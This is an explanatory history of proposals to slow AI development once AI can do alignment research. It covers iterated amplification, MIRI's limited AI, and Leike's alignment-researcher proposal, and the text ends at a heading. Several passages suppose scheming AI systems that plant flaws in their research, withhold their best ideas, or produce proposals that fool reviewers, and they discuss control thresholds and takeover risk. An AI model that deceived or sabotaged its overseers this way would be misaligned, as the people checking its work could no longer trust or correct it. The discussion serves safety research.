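# The history of plans to slow AI development once AI can do alignment research

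## What the plan proposes and what it assumes

A late slowdown is a deliberate slowdown or pause in AI development that begins only when AI systems can do safety research about as well as human experts. Some researchers and AI companies have proposed developing AI to that point, then holding back further progress while many copies of the systems work out how to make more capable systems safe. The proposal grew out of a worry that AI may improve faster than human safety researchers, who are few and slow, can study it. If AI systems did the research, a delay of a few months might be long enough for them to do work that would take people years.

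### Basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed is misaligned, but the problem is small and visible. Misalignment is more worrying when users can no longer see it. Alignment research is technical work to find and test ways to align AI systems, for instance by checking whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, for instance by finding a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power.

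Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from biology to diplomacy. A chess program that no human can beat doesn't count, because it excels at only one task.

Some researchers expect superintelligence to arrive abruptly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. For example, a company's AI systems, as good as its best engineers, might find a better training method in a month. The company would use it to train their successors, which might find the next improvement in a week. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that AI systems only as clever as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, each copy would get seven and a half years of thinking time in three months, though experiments would still take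 as long as the computers took to run them. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the safety researcher Joshua Clymer treats it as plausible that vastly superhuman AI could follow within a year after AI software research is automated.

A developer's lead is the time its rivals would need to reach its current level of technology. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader can pause development for almost six months without being overtaken. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls such a pause "burning a lead" in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it.

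A pause temporarily stops capability growth, while a slowdown only reduces its rate. A company pauses if, for example, it trains nothing stronger than its current model for three months. A US company slows down if it could move faster but only matches the speed its Chinese competitors would reach anyway. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), a set of draft notes, calls this "China match". The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about how governments should act, describes a much longer slowdown, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

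### The plan in steps

In its simplest form the plan has four steps.

1. Developers keep raising AI capabilities until their systems can do research at the level of human experts. Meanwhile they prepare security and ways of supervising AI researchers.
2. At that level they stop the growth of general capabilities, or slow it sharply.
3. They run many copies of the systems on alignment research and check the results.
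4. They build the next, more capable level only when they know how to make it safe.

The roadmap gives more exact markers for this sequence. Preparation ends roughly when AI triples the speed of the labour that goes into AI research. The pause begins at a threshold called Min-H, the lowest level of general capability at which AI systems could take over both AI research and continuing safety work. Systems at Min-H need not be aligned when the pause begins, because its purpose is to align them.

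The reason for waiting until then is that developers can delay for only a limited time, and each month of delay produces more alignment research once AI systems can do the research. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), makes much the same case but doubts that there is a fixed amount of willingness to slow down. An early slowdown might make a later one easier, because companies and governments would have practised. Developers who race to the edge of danger while promising to slow down at the last moment also give everyone else good reason to doubt them.

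Advocates differ over the fourth step. In the roadmap, a single pause ends in a hand-off, when humans stop checking AI research in substance and rely on the AI systems' judgement to manage the rest of the intelligence explosion. Carlsmith prefers restraint that is renewed at each new level of capability, with new standards for developers to meet before they continue. The roadmap's version depends heavily on a single decision to trust a particular set of AI systems, and a mistake in that decision may be irreversible. Carlsmith's version requires governments and companies to maintain restraint for much longer.

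### What has to be true for it to work

The plan requires AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Carlsmith calls the range between those points a "sweet spot", where AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The roadmap makes this condition precise with a second threshold, Max-C, which is the highest capability at which control techniques still work. These techniques, such as monitoring and restricted access, prevent serious harm even from a misaligned system. In the comfortable case, Max-C is at or above Min-H.

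The sweet spot might not exist, or developers might pass through it before they can use it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives one reason for optimism: any AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of top-level alignment research, so the useful systems should arrive no later than the dangerous ones. But they might still not arrive early enough to help. If control techniques stopped working below Min-H, the roadmap would generally still have developers continue to Min-H and accept some risk of losing control on the way, to save their limited time for the stage where it is expected to matter most. So even under the roadmap, the assumption that AI will be useful before it is dangerous rests partly on a hope about how much danger a developer can tolerate.

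The research also has to be good, and people have to be able to tell that it is. They can examine the output by reading an AI system's paper and rerunning its experiment. They can also examine the process behind it by testing the system on problems with known answers, looking at its internal workings, and inferring how it will behave where no answer key exists. Carlsmith points out that the difficulty of evaluating research varies a great deal with the kind of work. Much capabilities research can be judged by whether a metric improved. A good deal of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which humanity has a decent record of judging. Some alignment research is conceptual, such as an argument that a training method will keep working in systems smarter than any yet built. The main way to check such work is for people to think hard about it. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance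 would always enable them to judge it well, just as it would not obviously enable average online gig workers to referee new work in string theory.

If AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, automating research at full speed makes the safety problem worse, which is an argument for slowing down. But this unevenness also means that the time gained by slowing down yields less alignment progress than one would expect from the number of AI researchers alone.

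Dishonest AI systems would make checking harder still. A scheming system hides its real aims and works against human oversight, so it might plant flaws in its research or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems that can do expert-level research may well not scheme. He suggests automating experimental research first, because people can test it, and using the results to build better ways of checking the rest.

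Hand-off requires more than this, because the AI systems are then by definition doing work that humans don't check. Redwood Research recommends deferring to AI only slightly above the minimum capability needed for safety research, because it considers smarter systems harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. Good behaviour at that level might still not carry over to more capable systems. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 podcast interview written up by Tom Reed that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would still work as AI went from human-level to superhuman.

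The last requirement is that whoever is ahead at the critical moment must be able and willing to slow down. The roadmap assumes this by positing a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, whose leaders would make major sacrifices but are biased towards proceeding. Even so, it calls takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan, because the assumed time and resources are too small for real confidence. It also expects actual companies to behave less reasonably, by scaling past the thresholds too quickly.

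A company can't use its whole lead for the pause, because the AI systems need some of it after the hand-off to align their successors before a rival catches up. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a better than 90% chance that about one month would be enough, provided the systems start out well aligned and competent. On that estimate, a company with a six-month lead would have about five months for everything else, but it would be guessing how to divide the time.

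Longer slowdowns need more than one company. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts the possibilities by political will. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months for concentrated safety work, a US government effort one to three years, and a strong international agreement about ten years. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% in the international case to 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, and the cases differ in effort as well as time, but the range suggests how much the plan's chance of success depends on this third assumption.

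### Two ideas that come apart

The plan joins an idea about who does alignment research to an idea about when development should slow. Either can stand alone.

Jan Leike's 2022 proposal to first build an AI alignment researcher is a plan to automate alignment research. Someone can accept it and see no need for a slowdown if they expect AI labour to improve safety at least as fast as capabilities. Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up capabilities research and one in which it speeds up safety work. People can try to make the safety loop outpace the capabilities loop, or they can restrain the capabilities loop. Only restraint involves slowing down, and Carlsmith thinks hard versions of the alignment problem will call for it even when automation succeeds.

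One can also argue for this timing without assuming much automation of alignment research. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends in many scenarios moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he deliberately leaves loosely defined) and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His main reason is that safety researchers can study only precursors to AGI until it exists. Once they can study the system itself, he expects very rapid progress for weeks to months, then perhaps a year of slower but still fast gains, then diminishing returns. Help from the AI adds to the initial progress, but the argument would hold, in weaker form, if humans did all the work.

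The plan assumes that slowing AI development and using AI for alignment research make each other more valuable, because AI can do more research in the extra time. This reasoning fails if nobody can rely on the research, and it is much weaker if alignment turns out to need very little work.

### Three rival plans

People who worry about superintelligence have drawn quite different conclusions, and the debate over pausing AI development that began in 2023 was partly among them.

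| Plan | When development slows | Who does most of the alignment work | Length of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late slowdown | When AI reaches expert-level alignment research | AI systems, with human checking at first | Months to a few years |
| Pause now | At once | Human researchers, with current AI tools | Varies by proposal |
| Automate at full speed | No planned slowdown | AI systems | None |
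| Long ban | At once, worldwide | People, perhaps with enhanced intelligence | Decades |

Bostrom's model helps show which beliefs support which plan. He weighs the chance of catastrophe if developers launched superintelligence today against the rate at which further safety work would lower that chance. He counts only the interests of people now alive, for whom every year of delay means deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. On those terms, a low starting risk usually favours launching as soon as possible. The longest worthwhile delays come when risk is high and safety work lowers it at a moderate-to-slow rate. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. Under this model, never launching is best only if the starting risk is extreme and progress is close to nil. The difficulty of alignment therefore involves at least two questions,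 how dangerous superintelligence would be now and how quickly research would change that. The rival plans also raise the question of whose research it would be.

Someone might favor automating at full speed because they think alignment is fairly easy, or that AI will make it easy in time. They might also favor it because they expect a leader who slowed down to lose the lead to a more careless rival. Carlsmith objects that even if automation succeeds, developers will be frantically doing alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion, with little time to correct a wrong result.

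Pausing now appeals to people who think alignment needs years more work and that human researchers can do a useful share of it. It also avoids building AI systems that are nearly capable of taking over, which a late slowdown does deliberately. In January 2025, Clymer argued against pausing then, saying that current AI systems posed little extreme risk and that one company's restraint was unlikely to slow the others. He advised a safety-minded developer to scale aggressively until AI could speed up AI software research about threefold. His premises about risk and restraint stop holding as systems improve and politics shift, so his argument is little help in deciding whether to pause at any particular later date.

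A ban lasting decades makes most sense to someone who thinks that neither present-day humans nor any AI they could safely use can solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold roughly this view. As Bostrom summarises their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. They would use the time to create people with enhanced intelligence, who might then solve alignment.

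Carlsmith's main doubt is whether a ban could last that long. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would presumably slow under a ban, but inspectors would find algorithm research much harder to detect than data centres. He concludes that a pause of a few years looks feasible but one of decades may not be.

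A late slowdown makes sense to someone who believes alignment is hard enough that full speed would probably fail, but tractable enough that a few months or years of expert-level AI research could solve it, or at least settle the next step. Even people who accept both ideas differ widely on how much time is needed. In *AI 2040*, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes it, a verified deal between the United States and China allows a cautious decade for solving alignment, many times longer than a single company's lead could provide. Clymer passed over an immediate shutdown because he was uncertain how hard safety would be, and he thought a shutdown most promising if it was very hard. Carlsmith adds that automated alignment research could reduce that uncertainty. If the research kept failing or kept finding signs of danger, that would be evidence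 for a much longer halt.

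## 1965 to 2021: Early ideas about using AI to align AI

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, is the source of both the best-known account of an intelligence explosion and the idea that a machine might help people control it. Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, roughly what people now call superintelligence, to design better machines than any human could. It would therefore be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often leave out that condition, according to Gizmodo. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, which argues for building the machine soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

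Six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. That left people to get the machine's aims right, but by 1965 Good thought the machine might help with its own control, an early form of the idea that AI could do alignment research. But a machine that would give honest advice about how to control it must already be fairly well aligned, and one with other aims could give advice that sounded just as good.

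### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021, proposed a way around this difficulty called iterated amplification. Developers would start with a model too weak to be dangerous and use it to help supervise the training of a slightly stronger one.

It addresses the problem of how developers can tell, during training, whether a model's answers are good. A computer can check who won a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph, but it's much harder to judge which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. A model that copies human judgements will repeat human mistakes, and seeing how a design turns out may take ten years. If developers reward the model for pleasing its human judges, it may learn to produce plans that only look good. Christiano wanted the model itself to help the judges.

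The method repeats a cycle:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and divides it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train a new model to give the team's final answer directly.
4. The person starts again with copies of the new model, and this stronger team takes on harder questions.

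*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the researcher Evan Hubinger, defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version of the method, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). Each time M improves, Amp(M) improves too, so M always has something slightly better to learn from.

Suppose nine lockers each contain a slip of paper with the number of another locker. The slips lead from locker 1 to 4, then to 6, 2, 7, 5, 8, 3, 9 and back to 1. The current model can follow at most two slips, and the person can ask only two questions before answering.

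In the first round, the person has to find the locker four steps from locker 1. The person uses one copy of the model to find that locker 6 is two steps from locker 1, and a second copy to find that locker 7 is two steps from locker 6, so the person answers "7". Developers collect many such answers, for different starting points and arrangements of slips, and train a new model on them until it can take four steps at once.

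In the second round, the person has to find the locker eight steps from locker 1. They ask one copy of the new model which locker is four steps from locker 1 and get 7, then ask another copy which locker is four steps from locker 7 and get 9. The person answers "9", and developers train the next model to take eight steps at once. The person has still asked only two questions and done nothing harder than use the first answer in the second question. Three more rounds would produce a model that can take 64 steps at once.

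Mistakes can build up in the same way. If each copy in the first round is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the team is right about 90% of the time. Even if the new model copies the team perfectly, the second team is right only about 81% of the time. Christiano therefore wanted to add reliability amplification, a technique for combining copies that are usually right into a team that is almost always right. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as reasonable, describes this and other parts of the plan.

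Zhu also writes that most of the assurance that models stay aligned was supposed to come from inspection, correcting a common belief that the plan relies on imitation alone. The team is more capable than the model it's training, so it should be able to recognise a harmful plan in that model's reasoning. Full inspections take a lot of resources, so the team would inspect at random and penalise any deception severely. This depends on reading a model's reasoning accurately, which Zhu lists as a major unsolved problem.

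### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the cycle on five computational puzzles. The locker example is a small version of the first puzzle. Dario Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

| Task | What the model had to find | Calls to the algorithm that divided questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many repetitions of one rearrangement | 7,000 |
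| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group to which a point in a network belongs | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

An algorithm written for each puzzle took the human's place in the cycle, dividing questions and combining answers. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate this algorithm, so that they could generate most of the training data without running the algorithm itself. The main model began by answering at random. It first learned to answer the questions that needed no help, then slightly harder ones.

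For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst modestly more training steps than direct training, and about twice the computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the examples of dividing a question in the table, which range from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands.

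This was good evidence that the cycle can be stable. A model can learn from a target that its own copies help to produce, without being given correct answers to the full questions. But each puzzle had a known method for dividing it into parts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no information about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also tested little of the safety case, since a fixed algorithm has no judgement for a model to manipulate.

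Christiano and colleagues thought the approach would probably work on real tasks because it only requires several copies of a model to do better together than one does alone. Ten copies that do only 10% better than one are inefficient, but they still give the model something to learn from. Many tasks that seem to need one mind can be divided into smaller questions, as when assessing a transport plan is split into questions about costs, routes and risks. It's less obvious how to divide the conceptual parts of alignment research.

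Amplification used copies of the model to help people supervise training, but people still invented the training method, so it was also not yet a plan for AI to do alignment research. Christiano expected the help to become more substantial. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he hoped his research would "help the future AI align the next AI". He compared this to breeding a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than humans, which could then work with him to breed something slightly smarter still. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, suspected that the friendliness would gradually break down over the generations. Christiano thought it plausible that each generation would be better than the last at preventing that, but said it was very hard to know.

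He was also comfortable handing over the problem to AI systems fairly early. He expected that after a small number of large improvements, they would be so much more intelligent than people that his own work would be obsolete. Instead of solving alignment in the same way, they might agree among themselves not to build more dangerous successors. That would be a kind of slowdown, but AI systems would arrange it after humans had left them the problem.

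### Making a slowdown unnecessary

Christiano wanted AI that was both aligned and competitive, meaning about as cheap and capable as the best unaligned AI that anyone could build. By the standard he set in 2017, the share of resources that developers spend on alignment should shrink towards zero as their systems become more powerful. Otherwise a country that held back its AI industry for safety's sake could lose out to a less careful one. In a 2018 podcast interview he said competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem. But he then guessed that about a third of the problem would remain without competition, because people would still want the benefits of AI quickly.

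If amplification had met that standard, developers would have had much less reason to slow down for alignment, because they could have built the safe version at nearly the same speed and cost. A slowdown becomes important if safe methods are uncompetitive or stop working above some level of capability.

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an undated essay on the website Arbital, Christiano thought society had a good chance of coping if safe AI was 10% less efficient than unsafe AI, but probably not if it was ten times less efficient. He estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage could multiply the relative influence of unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. Even a few reckless users would then matter a great deal, and stopping them would take very strict controls. Technical work that made safe AI 90% as efficient as unsafe AI would make the political problem far easier.

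One of the possible political solutions he listed was a single cautious project with a large lead, which could use safe but inefficient AI and might keep its lead "until safe-and-efficient AI can be developed". This is close to the later idea of using a lead to work on alignment, but he didn't tie it to the point when AI could do alignment research, and he was sceptical of most such solutions. He thought a tenfold handicap might be tolerable if AI went from unremarkable to radically superhuman in days or weeks, because the first developer would then be far enough ahead to take ten weeks over something that might have taken one. He considered such a rapid change unlikely. In the 2018 interview he expected early developers to have little time to spare, since the world would already contain plenty of AI that was almost as good.

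The case for a late slowdown is more direct if alignment methods stop working above some level of capability, because people then have an obvious reason to stop at that level and use the AI to look for a better method. Christiano recognised that many approaches would fail as systems became more powerful, and he wanted "scalable" ones that wouldn't. But in these writings he doesn't recommend stopping when a method reaches its limit.

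In 2019, AI Impacts asked him how he would react to learning that AI built with methods like those then in use was impossible to align. He replied that the lack of a perfectly scalable method would not necessarily be damning, because a method might still work almost all the time. If no such method worked at all, he said, people might just decline to build the AI, especially if the evidence convinced a broad range of them. He treated restraint as one of several ways things might turn out well, and did not specify when in AI development it would happen.

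The closest match is an example in Zhu's account, in which two countries in an arms race build AI systems that stay under their operators' control. The systems help the countries negotiate a treaty, which brings peace and stability. Foundational problems of AI safety are solved during this period, before anyone builds a provably safe AI that can improve itself. As in a late slowdown, the countries gain time after they have useful AI and use some of it for safety. But Zhu doesn't specify that AI does the safety research or recommend a level at which to stop. The example also starts from AI that is already aligned, whereas a late slowdown may begin with systems whose alignment is still in doubt. Zhu offers the example only as an illustration, and also gives a more pessimistic version in which the countries go to war and the winner sets up a world government.

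In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) conceded that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, but he still thought the work would have a high impact. On this view, alignment gives people more time to learn to coordinate. Advocates of a late slowdown instead want people to coordinate first, at least briefly, to allow more time for alignment.

### MIRI's limited AI

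MIRI was willing to give up competitiveness. Bergal (2019), summarising the interview for AI Impacts, described MIRI's goal as building a narrow aligned AI without destroying the world. The example given in the interview was an AI that could work out how to copy a strawberry without seriously damaging anything else. Christiano found competitiveness hard even to define in that setting, and attributed MIRI's more modest target partly to its greater pessimism about alignment.

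A limited AI that could do one sufficiently important thing would not have to win customers or keep up with rivals for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called such an action a pivotal act. It was meant to end the period of danger, for instance by preventing anyone else from building an AI that could destroy humanity. People could then take as long as they needed to work out how to align more capable systems.

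MIRI's strategy therefore also placed a long delay after the arrival of powerful AI. A limited AI would secure the delay, and the remaining alignment work could wait until then. In a late slowdown, by contrast, people secure the delay and AI does much of the research during it. MIRI's limited AI would have to be powerful enough to change the course of world history and work safely the first time, and someone would have to decide to use it on everyone else's behalf. Christiano doubted that it would be feasible or desirable for an early AI project to take over the world, except in exotic situations.

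### Yudkowsky's objections to amplification

In 2018 Yudkowsky explained why he didn't expect amplification to work, and Christiano answered him point by point. Yudkowsky first argued that good people don't necessarily make a good organisation, particularly if none of them understands what the organisation is doing. He imagined people who each follow a small part of a set of instructions and together carry out the steps of a powerful AI program. Their good intentions wouldn't affect the program's aims, because none of them would know what it was planning. Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He hoped to start with weak systems free of these, and to combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing any.

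Yudkowsky also doubted that the team would be clever enough. He asked how a series of agents who each started with only arithmetic and worked for one day could invent an advanced method of training neural networks, when that method depends on calculus. He allowed that they might carry out a program that invented it, but then they wouldn't understand the result, and the first objection would apply again. Christiano replied that people who together think for long enough eventually reach good answers, even if each has only a short time. He thought they disagreed about how far intellectual work can be divided, and suggested finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed. The 2018 experiments didn't settle the disagreement, because the researchers had chosen puzzles they already knew how to divide.

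The training step also worried Yudkowsky. He found it exciting that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, but thought an inexact one might not be. It's easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly send phone signals. Exact imitation also requires more ability than the person has, just as copying a great Go player's style perfectly would be harder than beating that player. So developers might need a dangerously powerful AI before they could take the first step.

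Christiano thought perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan didn't rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some view of a model's internal reasoning could detect harmful side effects, and that other techniques would prevent rare but disastrous failures. He called both problems hard and said he would largely give up hope if either proved impossible to solve. Language models have since become good enough at imitating human writing to do useful work without being superintelligent. This weakens the claim that developers would need an extremely powerful AI to get started, but it doesn't show whether an imperfect imitation keeps a person's good intentions.

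Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on how much an alignment scheme could slow a project down. One version of the scheme, as Yudkowsky understood it, trained a million AI systems and compared their predictions to catch any that were dishonest. A project that ran a million times slower than its competitors would plainly fail, but Yudkowsky was willing to consider one that ran about 20 times slower. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky also expected a long, unavoidable delay between when someone could first build very powerful AI and when someone could align it. A deliberate slowdown would be one way to get through that delay, but he didn't believe that governments would manage the worldwide control that a very slow scheme would need.

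Overall, he concluded that amplification would not produce a powerful aligned AI unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. This is a sharper form of the problem with Good's condition. Christiano granted most of the difficulties but did not accept the conclusion, and pointed out that other approaches to alignment faced many of the same problems. Because he started small, he could explain better than Good where the first trustworthy machine would come from. He had not shown, or claimed to have shown, that the machines would stay trustworthy through each step.

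In *AMA*, an online question session in the spring of 2021, Christiano said he had reached a clear picture of amplification's limits and moved on to new research. He had left OpenAI to do more theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center. He thought there was about an even chance of finding an alignment algorithm for powerful systems that looked on paper as if it should just work, and said most people around him thought it less likely. He also listed ways his own work might do harm, such as giving social cover to irresponsible projects that pretended to contribute to alignment, which would make it harder for the world to coordinate to block them.

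That December Christiano predicted on Daniel Filan's podcast that it would probably take one to five years to get from AI that had doubled human productivity to AI that made human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might put the gap at about a month. A late slowdown would try to lengthen roughly this interval, when AI can help but human work still matters. Christiano compared alignment to other risks that arise early in the transition, before AI is competent enough to do much about them, so people have to do much of the work. He returned to the question of delegating alignment to AI in 2022.

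## 2022: Jan Leike's proposal to build an AI alignment researcher first

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to align more capable systems. A minimal viable product is a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use, and Leike's would be an AI alignment researcher.

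Leike proposed building an AI alignment researcher first because he thought people might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment themselves. He believed that humanity can currently solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that better AI would enlarge that share. Unlike iterated amplification, his proposal relied on AI systems to invent alignment methods, so it didn't depend on people having fundamentally new ideas about alignment.

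The system wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work much faster than them and try many things in parallel. People could then choose the best results. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. Carlsmith later adopted the term "alignment MVP" for a system at the level of top human experts.

Leike didn't think the system had to be fully aligned either. It could do research without acting in the outside world or using the open internet. It could even withhold some of what it knew, as long as it sometimes gave helpful information. He thought existing training techniques might be enough. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. Another was recursive reward modelling, in which already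 trained models help people rate the next one.

The proposal also offered a way to turn money into alignment progress. In 2022 alignment researchers had more promising projects than people to work on them, and a company can't quickly turn money into experienced researchers. But it can buy computing power, and if AI systems did the research, it could use that power to run more of them.

### The drawback Leike conceded

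Leike accepted that a system very similar to the AI alignment researcher he proposed might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. Experimental alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine learning researchers, such as writing code and running experiments. So by the time an AI system could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating the research that makes AI more capable.

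Leike replied that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway. He thought this depended mostly on how capable models became, so work on an alignment MVP wouldn't change the overall rate of AI progress. That is a fair answer to the charge that his team would hasten the danger, but alignment research could still fall behind, whoever caused the acceleration.

Leike didn't propose slowing AI development. He didn't name a capability level at which developers should stop or suggest that they delay the next model until the automated alignment researcher had finished its work.

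### Four ways delegation could fail

Paul Christiano largely agreed with Leike. Discussing the post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that weak AI systems that help with alignment were a significant part of his optimism, and a major reason his own work might not matter in the long term. But he listed four ways delegating alignment to AI could fail, as reasons for people to do alignment research in advance.

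AI systems might be better at causing trouble than at alignment, and so become catastrophically dangerous before they solved it. Christiano thought a milder version was more realistic, in which AI did most of the alignment work but people had to do the parts it was bad at.

The work might also be very hard to oversee, because it's hard to tell what counts as progress. People who are good at alignment would have a better idea of what to look for, and could train AI researchers accordingly.

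Some of the work might have to happen in a fixed order. Five two-month experiments that each depend on the previous result take ten months, however many AI researchers are available. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* attributes a similar point to Nate Soares of MIRI, who suggested that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if other parts aren't. Christiano thought people could shorten the sequence by starting early on the parts they already recognised as necessary.

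The last item on Christiano's list is that alignment might not be solvable. The earlier people learned this, the better they could respond, for instance by "actually avoiding dangerous forms of AI altogether". This is the list's only mention of restraint, and he didn't suggest a pause in which AI systems would do research.

A slowdown would help most directly with the third problem, because it adds calendar time. It would do little about the second unless people used that time to find better ways of checking the work. The first is a reason not to wait too long before slowing down.

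Christiano concluded that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research oneself. He suspected that the best argument for people doing the research was that they would learn how to automate it.

### Can people judge the research?

Leike's idea of picking the best of a million proposals works only if someone can tell which is best. He thought people often could, because he found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. He made the same argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023.

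John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that this missed the main problem. Developers who select proposals that look promising to a reviewer also select those that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Wentworth thought that where this was the main difficulty, judging a proposal was no easier than producing one.

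Christiano thought the difference in difficulty between recognising a good answer and finding one depended on the field. In mathematics, recognising one is much easier, and the same is often true in physics and computer science. The gap is smaller in other fields, where experts rely on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between kinds of alignment research.

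Wentworth answered that mathematics and physics are easy to judge because their main concepts already have precise, robust definitions, which alignment still lacks. Christiano replied that good definitions are easier to recognise than to invent. For example, mathematicians took more than a century to find the modern definition of a limit in calculus, but a student can see why it works in an afternoon.

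#### The counting argument

Wentworth also argued that, of all the possible ten-page documents a reviewer would accept as a good alignment proposal, only a small fraction would work. He reasoned that a proposal that works has to meet complicated conditions beyond the reviewer's standards, and that each added condition greatly reduces the number of documents that qualify.

Suppose a proposal consists of 12 yes-or-no design choices, giving 4,096 possible proposals. The reviewer can check five of the choices, so 128 proposals look good. To work, a proposal must also get right four other choices that the reviewer can't check. Only eight of the 128 proposals work, or one in 16. Generating a million candidates and keeping the ones the reviewer likes best doesn't help, because the reviewer can't tell which of them get those four choices right.

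Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to people. If it were right, almost everything that human researchers wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad, which he thought was only partly true. In the example, the odds are one in 16 only if the author chooses at random among the 128 proposals that look good. An author who is trying to make the proposal work may also get the hidden choices right.

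He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to "sociopathic humans", capable researchers who would be happy to deceive the reviewer, and to ask whether they would find it easier to bluff or to do the job. He thought bluffing was obviously easier in a short review. In a long one, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expected that doing good work would rapidly become easier, though this would depend on the kind of work.

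Wentworth saw a difference between people and AI here. People can examine how they arrived at an idea, and can trust that process as well as the result. They can also explain their reasoning to others, which gives those others some protection because a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI system probably thinks very differently from people, so inventing a human-looking train of thought might be easier for it than following one.

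Wentworth and Christiano ended up agreeing that they disagreed about how much the reviewer's ability mattered. Wentworth thought it made little difference to the argument, while Christiano thought it decided whether delegating alignment was easier than doing it. In the example, it makes a large difference. A reviewer who learns to check two of the four hidden choices reduces the 128 acceptable proposals to 32. Eight of those work, so the chance that an acceptable proposal works rises from one in 16 to one in four.

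But another commenter used much larger numbers, supposing that 2^200 possible proposals look promising and 2^100 of them are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have about one chance in 10^30 of working, and two more checks would hardly matter. All of these numbers are invented. The argument explains well how hidden requirements can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong proposal, but its strength depends on how many such requirements there are and how the AI system chooses its proposals, and nobody in the discussion had evidence about either.

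#### Help from AI reviewers

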